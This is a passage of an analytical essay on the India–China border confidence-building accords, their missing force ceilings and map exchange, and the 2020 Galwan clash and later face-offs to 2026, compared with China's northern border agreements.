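(Gokhale's quotation of the article has 77 millimetres for the guns. Sidhu and Yuan give 75, like the fact-sheet, and that is probably the right figure.)

The Moscow agreement counts only artillery of 122 millimetres or more. The lower Indian threshold would also have covered lighter guns, which armies can move more easily in mountains. The Indian list also includes surface-to-air missiles, for which the Moscow agreement has no ceiling, but it leaves out combat aircraft and helicopters, which the Moscow agreement limits.

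Under the same article, the ceilings must follow mutual and equal security, with due consideration for the terrain, roads and other infrastructure, and the time each side needs to bring troops and weapons in or take them out. India thus got its main concern into the treaty. Indian writers still rely on the clause. A book extract in The Wire cites it to argue that India should be very careful about withdrawing troops, since it would need longer to bring them back.

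However, the accord does not assign weights to the factors. It does not specify how many extra soldiers a poor road would justify, or whether the calculation should change if the road is improved. It also limits the exchange of data to the forces to be reduced or limited, so neither side had to declare anything until they agreed on which forces and zones to include. The Shanghai agreement, by contrast, requires data from both sides although it sets no ceilings.

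The rules on day-to-day military activity are much more definite. Under Article IV, both sides must avoid exercises of more than one division (about 15,000 troops) close to the LAC. Each side must also notify the other before holding an exercise of more than one brigade group (about 5,000 troops). Sidhu and Yuan point out that the accord sets numbers for soldiers, who are hard to count from a distance, but not for tanks and guns, which are easier to count.

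Article V bars combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the line unless their side has given prior notice. Unarmed transport aircraft, survey aircraft and helicopters may fly up to the line, and military aircraft may cross it only with prior clearance. Article VI prohibits firing, blasting and hunting within two kilometres of the line, with some exceptions. If patrols meet face to face, they must show restraint and the two sides must consult immediately.

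The ban on gunfire reduces the danger that a meeting between patrols will turn into a battle. The ban on blasting makes it harder to build roads and bunkers in rock, which often requires explosives. New construction near the line is likely to alarm the other side. Both bans apply to forces of any size.

Other articles provide for regular meetings between border commanders, telephone links between their meeting points, and exchanges of information on natural disasters and epidemics. Under Article IX, either side may ask for clarification if a doubtful situation develops or if it doubts that the other is observing the accord. The fact-sheet mentions no deadline for the answer, whereas the Shanghai agreement sets one. The Indian accord also gives the side with doubts no right to an on-site inspection.

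### An exercise of 16,000 troops on two borders

The exercise rules are the easiest part of the Indian accord to compare with the United Nations text of the Shanghai agreement. Suppose China holds two military exercises of 16,000 soldiers each, one near the LAC and one on the eastern section of its border with Russia.

| | Near the LAC | Eastern section of the Russian–Chinese border |
|---|---|---|
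| Size limit | Above it: both sides must avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 | Far below it: the limit is 40,000 |
| Notice of the exercise | Compulsory, above about 5,000 | Voluntary, from 9,000 |
| Notice of troops arriving | No separate rule | Compulsory if 9,000 or more come from outside the zone |
| Observers | No provision | Voluntary and reciprocal, from 13,000 |
| Area | "In close proximity" to the line | Within 100 kilometres of the border |

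On paper, the Indian rule is stricter. China should not hold the exercise near the LAC, but it could hold the same exercise near the Russian border without giving notice if the soldiers already served in the zone. The notice rule for smaller exercises is also stricter, since China would have to notify India, but not Russia, of an exercise with 6,000 soldiers.

The difference probably reflects the terrain more than any special caution about India. A division, which is an ordinary force in the Russian Far East, is a very large one in the high Himalayas. The Shanghai limit is 4,000 on the western section of the northern border, much of which is mountainous, so the 16,000 soldiers could not exercise there either.

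The wording of the Indian rule weakens its numerical limits. The Shanghai agreement provides that the parties "shall not conduct" exercises above the limit, whereas India and China only agreed to avoid them. Gokhale calls the Indian rule a prohibition, but a government that held such an exercise could claim that it had tried to avoid it and had no choice. The phrase "close proximity" is also vague. India and China could dispute whether any rule applied to an exercise 60 kilometres from the LAC, whereas one at that distance from the Russian border is clearly inside the Shanghai agreement's zone.

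With India, China accepted a lower threshold for compulsory notice of exercises than it had with Russia seven months earlier. Reluctance to notify India of exercises therefore cannot explain why the accords set no ceilings.

### Article X and the exchange of maps

Under Article X, full implementation of some of the accord's provisions depends on the two sides agreeing where the LAC runs. They agreed to speed up clarifying it and to exchange maps showing where each believed the whole line ran. Until they finished, they were to work out interim arrangements for the other measures. They signed a protocol on these in 2005, which is reproduced in Outlook's *Confidence Building Measures*.

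The condition affects every rule measured from the line. If the Indian version of the LAC in one valley runs 15 kilometres north of the Chinese version, an Indian fighter flying 12 kilometres south of the Indian version has kept the required distance on India's map but has crossed the line by three kilometres on China's. Either government could in good faith accuse the other of a violation or deny one.

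The two sides began with places where they already knew they disagreed. According to Gokhale's book, some accounts claim they identified eight disputed pockets. They then moved on to whole sectors. Outlook's *Fearful Asymmetry* reported a four-step plan in which the two sides would describe where they thought the line lay, exchange sample maps on an agreed scale, ask each other about the differences, and confirm the line. The LAC would be settled wherever the maps matched.

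They started with the middle sector, beside the Indian states of Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand, where Menon lists no significant differences. Diplomats and officers from both sides exchanged their maps in Beijing on 13 and 14 November 2000, according to *Indo-Sino Border Talks* (2000), an answer by India's Ministry of External Affairs to questions in parliament. The ministry said the next step was to compare the maps and identify the differences. The exchange was only the second of four steps, and it came four years after the accord was signed, in the sector that should have been easiest.

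In June 2002 China and India showed each other their maps of the western sector, which includes Aksai Chin, but did not exchange them. They never showed each other maps of the eastern sector. The work stopped in the spring of 2003.

That June the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, visited Beijing, and the two governments appointed special representatives to seek a political settlement of the whole boundary. Their joint declaration of 23 June 2003 still committed them to clarifying the LAC, according to a government answer in India's Parliament. But a boundary settlement would have made an agreed LAC unnecessary, so the new talks gave both governments a respectable reason to set the maps aside.

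### Indian and Chinese explanations

In September 2020, India's foreign ministry blamed China, stating that the process could not go on after 2003 because the Chinese side "did not show a willingness to pursue it", as Scroll.in's *Border tensions* reported. Gokhale also writes that China refused to resume the exchange despite Indian efforts, but he records the view of some experts that both countries had drawn maximalist lines. According to another report, when the two sides briefly showed each other maps in 2002, they found many more points of difference in the western sector than they had known about.

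Gokhale adds that no Chinese writer has yet clearly explained the change of mind in public. Chinese officials have commented on it only briefly and years later. When Prime Minister Narendra Modi asked for the work to resume in 2015, a senior Chinese foreign ministry official, Huang Xilian, replied that earlier attempts had "encountered difficulties", according to NDTV's *China wants agreement with India on code of conduct at border*. The Hindu's *LAC clarification not the only route to enhance border peace, says China* reports that he added that China would go ahead if clarification proved a building block in the negotiations, but not if it became a stumbling block.

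China's ambassador to India, Sun Weidong, gave a fuller reason at an online lecture in July 2020. When asked why clarification had stalled, he said that new disputes could arise if one side delimited the LAC according to its own understanding. This would depart from the original purpose of the exercise, according to the summary in the Institute of Chinese Studies' *India China Relations* (2020).

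Sun's argument is somewhat persuasive. A government cannot easily take back a map it has formally handed over, and its soldiers may feel bound to patrol up to the line on it. Each side also had reason to draw its line generously, because the LAC might one day influence the boundary and a modest line would mean giving up patrol routes. If the June 2002 maps contained claims that neither army had made before, the exercise had already added to the dispute.

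However, this argument does not justify stopping the map exchange. The 1996 accord required each government to share a map showing its own understanding of the line, precisely because those understandings differed. Refusing to compare maps did not remove the differences, and patrols still met, with less guidance about where to expect each other.

China instead offered a code of conduct to regulate how troops behave when they meet. IDSA's *China’s Preference for Border Peace and Control over Early Resolution* contrasts this with India's view that a clear line would itself ease tension. A clear line would make such meetings less likely. The institute also notes that the two governments had endorsed both clarification of the Line of Actual Control (LAC) and confidence-building measures in their 2005 agreement on the boundary question, so India was asking for something China had already accepted.

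The two national accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. If each side drew the line generously in its own favor, that could explain why the showing of maps in June 2002 went badly. China's statements support the Indian claim that Beijing did not want to try again. An undefined line probably also disadvantaged China less than India, since better roads on the Tibetan side let Chinese troops reach disputed ground more easily.

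### Why no ceilings followed

China and India had not seriously discussed ceilings for about four years when the effort to agree on western maps failed in June 2002. That failure therefore does not explain well what prevented the ceilings, even though Article X made full implementation of the accord depend on a shared line. The expert group discussed force reductions in 1994 and 1995 but could not agree on what mutual and equal security meant, and Gokhale has found no sign of serious talks on reductions after 1998.

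The northern agreements also show that states can accept ceilings before their boundary is settled. In 1997 China agreed to limits with Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan while parts of both boundaries were still in dispute. Uncertainty of a few kilometres, which matters a great deal to a patrol, matters much less when the limits cover a zone 100 kilometres deep. India and China could likewise have defined zones by named towns and garrisons. The comparison is imperfect, because the northern disputes were smaller and the states had a working process for settling them.

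The disagreement about equality was probably the greater obstacle. China could offer Russia the same number on both sides, but India had said from the beginning that it would not accept equal numbers. The accords restated India's objection as a principle both governments could sign, but the governments still had to agree on what the principle meant before they could set a figure.

India's priorities also contributed to the failure of the accords. Gokhale writes that the accords did not set an order for the three main tasks of clarifying the line, managing encounters between patrols, and reducing forces. In practice India put the first two, and from 2003 the special representatives' talks, ahead of reducing forces. He considers this a mistake because it dealt with incidents but left the forces behind them in place. His criticism is notable because he is a former head of India's diplomatic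 service, and Indian accounts more often blame China for the failure.

Ceilings also seemed less urgent in the 1990s than they do in hindsight. Sidhu and Yuan note that the terrain made it hard for either army to mass troops, and that India had reportedly moved 35,000 soldiers out of the eastern sector early in the decade. The frontier had been fairly quiet since 1987. Relations worsened after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. China cancelled a joint working group meeting due that November, and the group did not meet again until April 1999.

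The two sides did manage one small withdrawal, agreeing in August 1995 to pull their soldiers back from four posts in the Sumdorong Chu valley that stood only 50 to 100 yards apart. They did not agree on a joint way to verify this, so each army checked for itself that the posts stayed empty. Sidhu and Yuan proposed that the two armies begin developing verification with cases like this, using flights over the valley and visits to the posts. They also suggested ground sensors at the Spanggur Gap, a pass in the western sector about two kilometres wide. They thought both governments might accept sensors there but were unlikely to accept routine inspections of garrisons.

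Both governments kept building roads and strengthening their forces near the line, and China did so faster. Because the 1996 accord includes infrastructure and travel time among the factors for setting force ceilings, every new Chinese road gave India grounds to ask for a more favourable ceiling than it would have sought in 1996.

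## The India–China border after the accords: later protocols, the 2020 clash and the repair since

Between 2005 and 2013, India and China signed three more agreements on the conduct of their border forces. Each adds rules or meetings to keep encounters between soldiers from escalating. None limits the number of troops stationed behind those soldiers.

### The 2005 protocol on face-offs

The 1996 accord required patrols that met to show restraint, but it did not tell the officers on the spot what to do next. The Governments of India and China's *Modalities for the Implementation of Confidence Building Measures in the Military Field* (2005), a protocol of 11 April 2005, gives them a procedure:

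- Both sides stop their activities, advance no further and return to their bases at the same time.
- Each side informs its headquarters, and if necessary they consult at a border meeting or through diplomats.
- Neither side uses or threatens force at any point.
- Both sides behave courteously, avoid provocation and put up no marks or signs on the spot.

The 1993 rule works only if both officers agree where the Line of Actual Control (LAC) runs, whereas the protocol requires both patrols to leave regardless of which is right about its location.

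This works for two patrols that meet by accident, but much less well against soldiers who have come to stay. A party that has pitched tents can treat the camp as its base, and the protocol gives the other side no way to make it leave.

The protocol also sets a more precise rule on notice of exercises. A side holding an exercise of more than about 5,000 troops close to the LAC must give 15 days' notice at a flag meeting, a meeting of commanders at the border. The notice covers the type, level, length and area of the exercise and the units taking part. The other side can ask for clarification, but the answer may take another 15 days, so it could arrive on the day the exercise starts.

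The protocol keeps the weak duty to avoid exercises of more than about 15,000 troops, but if a side holds one anyway, its main force must not point towards the other country. It has no rule for troops who move up to the LAC without holding an exercise there.

### The 2012 mechanism and the 2013 agreement

After 2003 the special representatives dealt with the political settlement of the boundary, and local commanders dealt with incidents on their own stretches. The Indian and Chinese governments wanted a regular channel between these levels, and their *Establishment of a Working Mechanism for Consultation and Coordination* (2012) created one, usually known as the WMCC. A senior official from each foreign ministry leads it, and diplomats and military officers attend. It meets once or twice a year and may not discuss the boundary settlement.

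The WMCC can pass on information and look for ways to resolve an incident. It has no power to establish what happened on the ground, and it can hold an emergency meeting only if both sides agree. A government that wanted time to strengthen its position could therefore delay a meeting by withholding its agreement.

Where the two versions of the LAC overlap, a patrol might follow the other side's patrol to watch it or hurry it out, and the two could easily come to blows. Article VI of the *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement between India and China* (2013) forbids following or tailing patrols in such areas. Article VII gives each side the right to ask about doubtful activity there but sets no deadline for the answer. The two sides also agreed to share information on exercises, aircraft, demolition work and unmarked mines. Under the agreement, they "may also consider" a hotline between their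 military headquarters.

By 2013, the two governments had also moved far from their 1996 aim of clarifying the LAC. The 2005 protocol still referred to its "early clarification", but the 2013 agreement does not mention clarifying it. The agreement instead regulates conduct in areas with "no common understanding" of the line, which is close to China's preference for a code of conduct over an exchange of maps. Its preamble repeats the principle of mutual and equal security and adds that neither side will seek "unilateral superiority", but again gives no figures.

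### Standoffs in 2013, 2014 and 2017

In April 2013 Chinese soldiers pitched tents on the Depsang plains in the western sector, on ground India considers its own, and Indian soldiers camped opposite them. Both left after about three weeks. The two governments were negotiating the 2013 agreement at the time, according to *Border Defence Cooperation Agreement*, an article from the Indian institute IDSA.

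In September 2014, less than a year after India and China signed the Border Defence Cooperation Agreement, Indian troops stopped a Chinese party that was building a road near Chumar, in southern Ladakh. Hundreds of soldiers gathered on each side while President Xi Jinping was visiting India. They pulled back at the end of the month.

In June 2017 Indian soldiers entered the Doklam plateau, which both China and Bhutan claim, to stop Chinese engineers from extending a road. They faced Chinese troops there for more than ten weeks, until the two governments agreed to pull both forces back. Doklam is not on the disputed LAC, and China complained that India had crossed a boundary settled in 1890.

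Nobody died in these three standoffs, and diplomats helped end each one. But in all three, soldiers faced each other for weeks, which the 2005 procedure was supposed to prevent. Roads or camps had replaced chance meetings between patrols as the main problem.

### The fighting of 2020

In the spring of 2020 China moved large numbers of troops up to the LAC in eastern Ladakh, the Indian-held part of the western sector. According to Indian accounts, many of them came from an annual exercise on the plateau behind the line. Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with fists and stones beside Pangong Lake on 5 May, and again a few days later at Naku La in Sikkim, far to the east. Chinese troops also took up positions in the Galwan valley and around Gogra and Hot Springs, and blocked Indian patrols at Depsang. India sent reinforcements.

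Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed on steps to separate their troops. On the evening of 15 June an Indian colonel, Santosh Babu, led a party to a place in the Galwan valley where, according to Indian accounts, Chinese soldiers were supposed to have taken down a post. The two sides fought for hours in the dark, on steep ground above a freezing river. They used stones, iron rods and clubs, some studded with nails.

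India announced that 20 of its soldiers had died, including the colonel. China gave no figure until February 2021, when it acknowledged four dead. Some foreign reports put the Chinese losses much higher, but those figures are unconfirmed. The deaths were the first in fighting on the border since 1975.

At the end of August, Indian troops occupied heights south of Pangong Lake that overlooked Chinese positions. On 7 September soldiers fired warning shots there, the first gunfire on the border that either government had acknowledged in 45 years. China accused Indian troops of crossing the LAC and firing at a Chinese patrol that had come to talk. India replied that Chinese soldiers had approached an Indian position and fired in the air when Indian troops stood firm.

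### India's charge and China's reply

On 25 June 2020, India's foreign ministry said that China had been massing troops and weapons along the LAC since early May, in breach of the 1993 accord's promise to keep forces to a minimum level. It also accused Chinese troops of obstructing normal Indian patrols. In December the foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said China had given India five different explanations for the deployment. Indian analysts largely share the ministry's view. *Stabilising the Line of Actual Control* (2023), a brief from the Delhi Policy Group, an Indian think tank, attributes the breakdown of the confidence-building measures to Chinese violations.

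The Chinese foreign ministry gave the opposite account on 19 June. It said the whole Galwan valley was on the Chinese side of the LAC, that India had been building roads and bridges there since April, and that Indian troops had crossed the line on 6 May and put up fortifications. It also said that the Indian commanders had promised on 6 June not to patrol or build beyond the mouth of the Galwan River, but that Indian soldiers broke the promise on 15 June and attacked Chinese troops who had come to negotiate.

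India called this claim to the valley "exaggerated and untenable" and contrary to China's earlier position. Outsiders cannot determine who crossed which line that night, because the two governments have never exchanged maps of the sector. India was certainly building near the mouth of the river, so the Chinese complaint has some basis. But a quarrel over one valley does not explain why Chinese troops moved forward at several places within a few weeks, some more than 100 kilometres apart. These moves look much more like the result of a decision made well above the local commanders.

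### Which rules failed and which held

The promise to keep forces to a minimum failed. Both countries eventually placed tens of thousands of troops along the border (Pasricha 2026, *India says China has scaled back troop numbers along their border*). China moved first, so India has the better claim to have been responding. But without a ceiling, neither government could show when the other had broken the promise, and each could describe its own build-up as the minimum the situation required. In September 2020 the commanders agreed to stop sending more troops to the front line. This was the closest the two countries have come to a publicly announced limit on forces, but it included no figure and no means of verification.

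The rules on notice of large troop movements failed for a different reason, because the accords hardly required any notice. If the Chinese troops were exercising well behind the LAC and then moved forward, the exercise may have been too far away to require notice, and the advance was not an exercise. India could call the buildup a breach of the promise on force levels, but had a much weaker case under the rules on notice.

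The duty to respect the LAC failed wherever the two sides disagreed about its position. Each government accused the other of crossing it and denied doing so itself. The 2005 procedure for face-offs also failed at Galwan, where neither party withdrew to its base when they met and both used force.

The restraint on firearms partly held. Jaishankar said on 18 June that the Indian soldiers at Galwan had been carrying weapons but had not used them, citing the long practice under the 1996 and 2005 agreements. Chinese soldiers apparently did not shoot either. The habit was clearly strong, since it held even in a deadly hand-to-hand fight. It probably also kept the number of deaths far lower and stopped the fight from spreading along the valley.

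The restraint weakened afterwards. India reportedly allowed its commanders to use firearms in extraordinary circumstances. The shots fired in September followed, but they were warning shots, and neither government reported that anyone was hit. When soldiers fought again in December 2022, at Yangtse in the eastern sector, they used their hands and clubs, and men on both sides were injured. The ban on gunfire has probably lasted better than the other rules because a soldier can obey it without knowing where the LAC is, and because both sides can hear immediately if someone breaks it.

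The channels for talks also stayed open. The WMCC played a crucial part in managing the crisis, according to Hindustan Times' *India asks China to share details of upstream projects at border talks*. By May 2026 it had met 35 times, an average of more than two meetings a year since 2012. The Indian Express' *India, China Corps Commanders hold talks in Arunachal Pradesh* (2026) reports that commanders had met 23 times in eastern Ladakh by October 2025. These talks did not prevent the deaths at Galwan, nine days after senior commanders first met, but they produced the later withdrawals.

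### Buffer zones and the patrolling arrangement of 2024

Repairing the damage involved disengagement, which means pulling back troops who face each other at close range, and de-escalation, which means withdrawing the larger forces massed behind them. The two armies disengaged one place at a time and took more than four years to finish.

| Place in eastern Ladakh | Pull-back | What followed |
|---|---|---|
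| Galwan valley | July 2020 | Buffer zone |
| Pangong Lake | February 2021 | Buffer zone on the north bank; both sides left the heights on the south bank |
| Gogra | August 2021 | Buffer zone |
| Hot Springs | September 2022 | Buffer zone |
| Depsang and Demchok | October 2024 | Patrols resumed under an agreed arrangement |

In a buffer zone, neither army patrols or keeps posts. This prevents soldiers from meeting on disputed ground without requiring the two sides to agree on where the LAC runs. Each side can check fairly easily, by satellite or from a nearby ridge, whether the other has come back.

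However, a buffer zone can favour the side that claimed more. On the north bank of Pangong Lake, India held that the LAC ran at a spur known as Finger 8, and China placed it several kilometres further west, near Finger 4. The buffer zone covers the ground between them, which both countries claim. China has stopped patrolling there, and India can no longer patrol up to its own version of the line. *Tortuous journey of India-China talks* (2026), an opinion article in The Tribune, complains that India is in effect trading established patrolling rights for a fragile peace.

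This criticism has some merit, although China also removed positions it had built on the north bank in 2020. The Indian army's chief said in January 2025 that the halts to patrolling were only temporary. But the longer they last, the harder it will be for either army to return without starting another confrontation.

At Depsang and Demchok the two governments agreed to resume patrols instead of creating buffer zones, where neither side patrols. India announced the arrangement on 21 October 2024, and two days later Xi and Prime Minister Narendra Modi met at Kazan in Russia. Troops at both places then pulled back, and patrols began again. The governments have not published the terms. According to Indian press reports, each side tells the other when its patrols are going out, and the two have agreed on the patrols' size and frequency. If so, the arrangement keeps the two sides' patrols apart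 in time and is a small notification and limitation measure of a kind that the earlier accords lacked.

### De-escalation after 2024

India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, met as special representatives in New Delhi on 19 August 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Ten points of consensus for the 24th Round of Talks* (2025), they agreed to discuss de-escalation, "beginning with the principles and modalities thereof". Five years after the Galwan clash, the two sides had still not agreed on how to start withdrawing their extra troops.

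The two countries also agreed to set up an expert group on marking out parts of the boundary early, a working group on border management, and meetings of generals for the eastern and middle sectors. In 2017, China had proposed an early agreement on part of the boundary. India had resisted this for years because it wanted to settle the boundary as a whole (The Wire, 2026).

Some Chinese troops appear to have left. The Indian defence ministry's annual report, published in September 2026 and cited by Pasricha, describes a "significant reduction" in Chinese deployment during 2025. It mentions ten brigade-size forces "each" along the LAC and in traditional training areas, which seems to mean ten in each. If a Chinese combined-arms brigade has about 5,000 soldiers, about 50,000 would remain along the LAC and another 50,000 in the training areas.

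India gave no figures for its own troops and described their deployment as "robust". Both countries are still building roads and other infrastructure. The reduction in Chinese troops is an Indian estimate, but it is still fairly good evidence that the number has fallen, since India has no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. The reduction was China's decision, and China can reverse it without breaking any agreement.

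### The face-offs of 2026

The WMCC held its 35th meeting in Beijing on 27 May 2026. Both sides said they were satisfied with progress in keeping the border peaceful, according to Hindustan Times' *India, China to use diplomatic, military channels to resolve outstanding border issues* (2026). About two months later, reports emerged that troops were confronting each other in the eastern sector, near Taksing and the long-disputed Asaphila in Arunachal Pradesh.

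The reports disagree on where the Chinese tents stood. *India-China LAC face-off* (Indian Express, 2026) places them within six or seven kilometres of the LAC as India sees it, while *India-China Face-Off Continues In Arunachal Pradesh* (Free Press Journal, 2026) places them six or seven kilometres inside it. Only the second account would clearly mean that Chinese troops had camped on ground India claims to hold.

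India's foreign ministry blamed Chinese departures from established patrol patterns, The Indian Express reports. *China’s Arunachal Gambit* (Roy Chowdhury, 2026) reports that China calls its patrols routine. Pema Khandu, the chief minister of Arunachal Pradesh, gave a milder account than the ministry, saying that Indian soldiers go over to the other side and Chinese patrols sometimes cross to the Indian side (quoted in Sultan, 2026, *Arunachal CM calls India-China border face-offs ‘transgression, not intrusion’*).

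India described the 36th WMCC meeting, on 6 August, as "frank". The special representatives met again in Beijing on 25 August. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Eight Points of Outcomes and Consensus for the 25th Round of Talks* (2026) lists two more meeting points for senior commanders and two more military hotlines, in the eastern and middle sectors. The two sides also discussed how to improve their "understanding of the LAC in appropriate areas", which might reopen part of the work on maps that stopped in 2003.

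The eight points do not mention de-escalation, although the 2025 list included a promise to take it up. The groups on the boundary and on border management had also made little progress. A year after the decision to create them, they still had to start by agreeing on their terms of reference.

The new meeting arrangements were used almost at once. Senior commanders met on 6 September at Wacha, on the Indian side of the LAC, and the next day at Damai, on the Chinese side, according to The Tribune's *India and China hold 2 Corps Commander-level talks* (2026). In the 2005 protocol, the two governments had agreed in principle to open a meeting point in this area. A few days after the talks, Xi travelled to New Delhi for a BRICS summit and met Modi.

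The confrontation continued after the visit. On 22 October the head of the Indo-Tibetan Border Police, the Indian force that guards the border, said that face-offs had occurred at several places and were continuing. Free Press Journal reported no violence or casualties. The commanders' second round of talks, in November, lasted more than a week. On 22 November Bhattacharjya (2026), in *India-China military discussions, on for over 2 months, end for now*, quoted an unnamed source who called de-escalation "visible" on the ground and an analyst who described a "heavy deployment" of Indian troops.

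On 25 November India's foreign ministry said only that the talks had dealt with border management and outstanding issues, Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders' talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* reports. The ministry announced no withdrawal. By late November 2026, the two armies had disengaged in Ladakh and had perhaps begun to disengage in Arunachal Pradesh, but they had no agreed plan for reducing the forces behind the front in either sector.

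### Why the accords did not prevent 2020

The lack of an agreed line is the most common explanation. It explains well where confrontations happen and why both governments can claim to have obeyed the rules, but it does not explain the timing. The two versions of the LAC had overlapped since before 1993, yet for 27 years after the first accord the soldiers who met there did not kill one another. If India is right that China's claim to the whole Galwan valley was new, an agreed map would have made the Chinese advance an obvious breach but would not have physically stopped it. Beijing might still have hesitated longer to break an agreement openly than to exploit a vague one.

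Because the agreements had no verification provisions, India had no right in April and May 2020 to ask for an inspection of the Chinese troops gathering behind the LAC, and no declared figure to compare them with. India could have seen much of the movement through satellites and other intelligence, but it could not easily tell an exercise from preparations for an advance. A duty to announce troop arrivals would have given India a reason to demand an explanation earlier.

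The lack of verification may have contributed directly to the deaths on 15 June. If the Indian account is correct, Colonel Babu went to check whether the Chinese had withdrawn, and he had to do so with his own soldiers, at dusk, among troops who had been quarrelling with them for weeks. A small joint team of officers, with an agreed time and route, would have been much safer. But verification could not have done much about force levels, because the two governments had never agreed on any.

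Changes in interests and infrastructure best explain why the crisis came in 2020. In 1993 both governments wanted a quiet border, and neither could easily bring large forces to it. By 2020 China could move troops across Tibet quickly, and India was catching up. In 2019 India finished a road that runs past the mouth of the Galwan valley to its northern outpost at Daulat Beg Oldie. That year it also put Ladakh under direct rule from New Delhi, and China protested that this harmed its sovereignty. Beijing may have wanted to stop the Indian construction before it changed the local military balance, but this is an inference, because Beijing has never published its reasons.

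ETV Bharat's commentary *India-China Boundary Talks* (2026) concludes that confidence-building measures could not by themselves prevent confrontation once political trust had declined. This was true in 2020, but the loss of trust did not affect all the measures equally. The ban on gunfire largely survived it, while the much vaguer promise to keep forces at a minimum did not.

The governments' interests still differ. India maintains that the state of the border determines the whole relationship. Wang told Doval in August 2026 that the two sides should put the border question in "an appropriate position", according to Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026). China can therefore accept more hotlines and meetings, which let trade and summits continue, without much hurry to withdraw troops or define the line. India wants the same meetings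 to lead to changes on the ground, and has meanwhile kept its own troops forward.

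## When Beijing accepted limits, and when it did not

China has agreed to give notice of its military activity more readily than it has accepted ceilings or inspections. India obtained compulsory notice of exercises in 1996 but no ceilings or inspections. Russia and the three Central Asian states had obtained notice, ceilings and inspections by April 1997. The table compares these borders on seven conditions that might explain the difference. Russia and the Central Asian states signed the same texts, but the table lists them separately because their circumstances differed.

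| Condition | Russia | Central Asian states | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political relations repaired first | Yes, at the 1989 summit | No quarrel of their own with China after independence | Partly, from 1988 |
| Agreed boundary | Almost complete | Mostly agreed with Kazakhstan, partly with Kyrgyzstan, not with Tajikistan | None, and no agreed LAC |
| Equal obligations | Yes, apart from two Russian exemptions | Yes, as members of the Joint Party | India refused equal numbers |
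| Narrow zone without China's main forces | Yes | Yes | No zone agreed |
| Secrecy towards outsiders | Yes | Yes | No force data exchanged |
| Military balance | Russia stronger at first, then weakening | China far stronger, but Russia on their side | Disputed; China could reinforce faster |
| Chinese need for a quiet border | Isolation after Tiananmen | Unrest in Xinjiang | Isolation after Tiananmen |
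| **Result** | Notice, ceilings, inspection | Notice, ceilings, inspection | Notice and a weak limit on exercises |

### Better relations and an agreed boundary

On both frontiers, political relations improved before the governments signed any military agreement. Soviet and Chinese delegates argued about troops for much of the 1970s without result, and serious talks began only after the summit of May 1989. India and China signed their first accord almost five years after Rajiv Gandhi's visit. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute Pacific Forum, finds the same sequence in missile testing. Moscow and Beijing gave each other no notice of launches while they were hostile, and agreed to do so long after they had reconciled.

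Better relations seem to determine whether Beijing will negotiate and sign, but they are a much weaker guide to whether it will accept numerical limits or inspectors. When Boris Yeltsin visited Beijing in December 1992, the two governments signed a memorandum promising drastic cuts to forces in the border region by 2000 and a framework agreement by 1994. That agreement came three years late. India and China were on good enough terms to sign five texts between 1993 and 2013, but none of them contains a figure for standing forces.

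China does not seem to require an agreed boundary before it accepts ceilings or inspection. It accepted both on its borders with Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan while parts of those borders were still in dispute. The Indian case suggests that an agreed boundary matters more, and so does the Russian case, since China and Russia had settled nearly all of their border before they agreed on ceilings. Rules that apply within a few kilometres of the frontier do depend on an agreed line.

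Beijing's acceptance of limits may have depended on whether there was a working process for settling the boundary. China had one with all four former Soviet states in 1997, although the civil war in Tajikistan had interrupted the talks there. Its joint working group with India had not settled any part of the boundary.

### Equal numbers, a narrow zone and secrecy

Every ceiling that China accepted was the same for both sides. Officials describe the northern agreements in terms of equality. *Summit meetings among China, Russia, Kazakstan, Kirghistan and Tajikistan*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records Jiang Zemin telling Yeltsin in 1997 that their countries should treat each other as equals. Rashid Alimov, then head of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the regional body that grew out of the five-state meetings, told TASS (2016) that the Shanghai agreement rested on reciprocity.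 Governments say this about most agreements, so the equal ceilings are better evidence than the statements.

The failure to agree on limits with India seems to confirm that ceilings depend on equal numbers, although it was India that refused equal ceilings. China accepted the 1996 clause on terrain and travel time, but outsiders cannot tell whether it would also have accepted a lower ceiling than India's, because the two governments never got as far as discussing figures. In the north, China accepted one plainly unequal term when it let Russia close the areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok to inspectors. Equality therefore seems to matter more for numerical limits than for inspection.

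The depth of the zone probably did more to make both acceptable in Beijing. China got the narrow strip it had argued for, so the ceilings did not require it to give up anything at first, and foreign officers saw little of value. With India, a strip of the same depth would also have left out most Chinese troops in Tibet, yet no ceilings followed. A narrow zone may have been necessary for Chinese consent, but it was not enough to produce an agreement. None of the northern or Indian agreements limits China's strategic missiles, so the border record is not evidence of the terms Beijing would demand for such limits.

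The northern agreements provide for secrecy in their most intrusive duties, data exchange and inspection. But secrecy does not guarantee China's consent. China has refused to join the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary code from 2002 under which about 150 states send one another confidential notices of missile and space launches. According to Alberque and colleagues, Chinese officials object that established missile powers wrote the code and that it neglects developing countries. The notices may also be hard to keep secret among 150 governments.

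China publishes warnings to aircraft and ships before many missile tests, as aviation and maritime rules require. The warnings mark an area to avoid but don't name the weapon. China's concern for secrecy therefore seems to limit data exchange and inspection much more than simple notice.

### Military strength

A government might be more willing to accept equal limits when its opponent is weakening, because it no longer needs superior numbers to feel safe. The Russian case fits this explanation well. Russia's forces near China shrank throughout the talks, and by 1997 China could accept an equal ceiling without fearing them.

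This explanation does not fit the Central Asian states, because China was far stronger than all three combined and still accepted a low ceiling on forces along their borders. It might have demanded a higher one, although Russia's place in the Joint Party would have made that harder. The 1990 principles also count against the explanation, because China signed them while Soviet forces were still stronger.

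Chinese officials say that detailed nuclear disclosure would reveal more about China's small arsenal than about the much larger American and Russian ones. This is a reason for a weaker state to refuse data exchange and inspection, but China still agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia. The military balance may therefore affect how much China gives up by accepting a limit, but it does not seem to determine whether Beijing signs.

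### Insecurity at home

The best-known explanation of China's border settlements concerns its domestic politics. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the American political scientist M. Taylor Fravel asks why China settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes after 1949, usually receiving less than half of the contested land.

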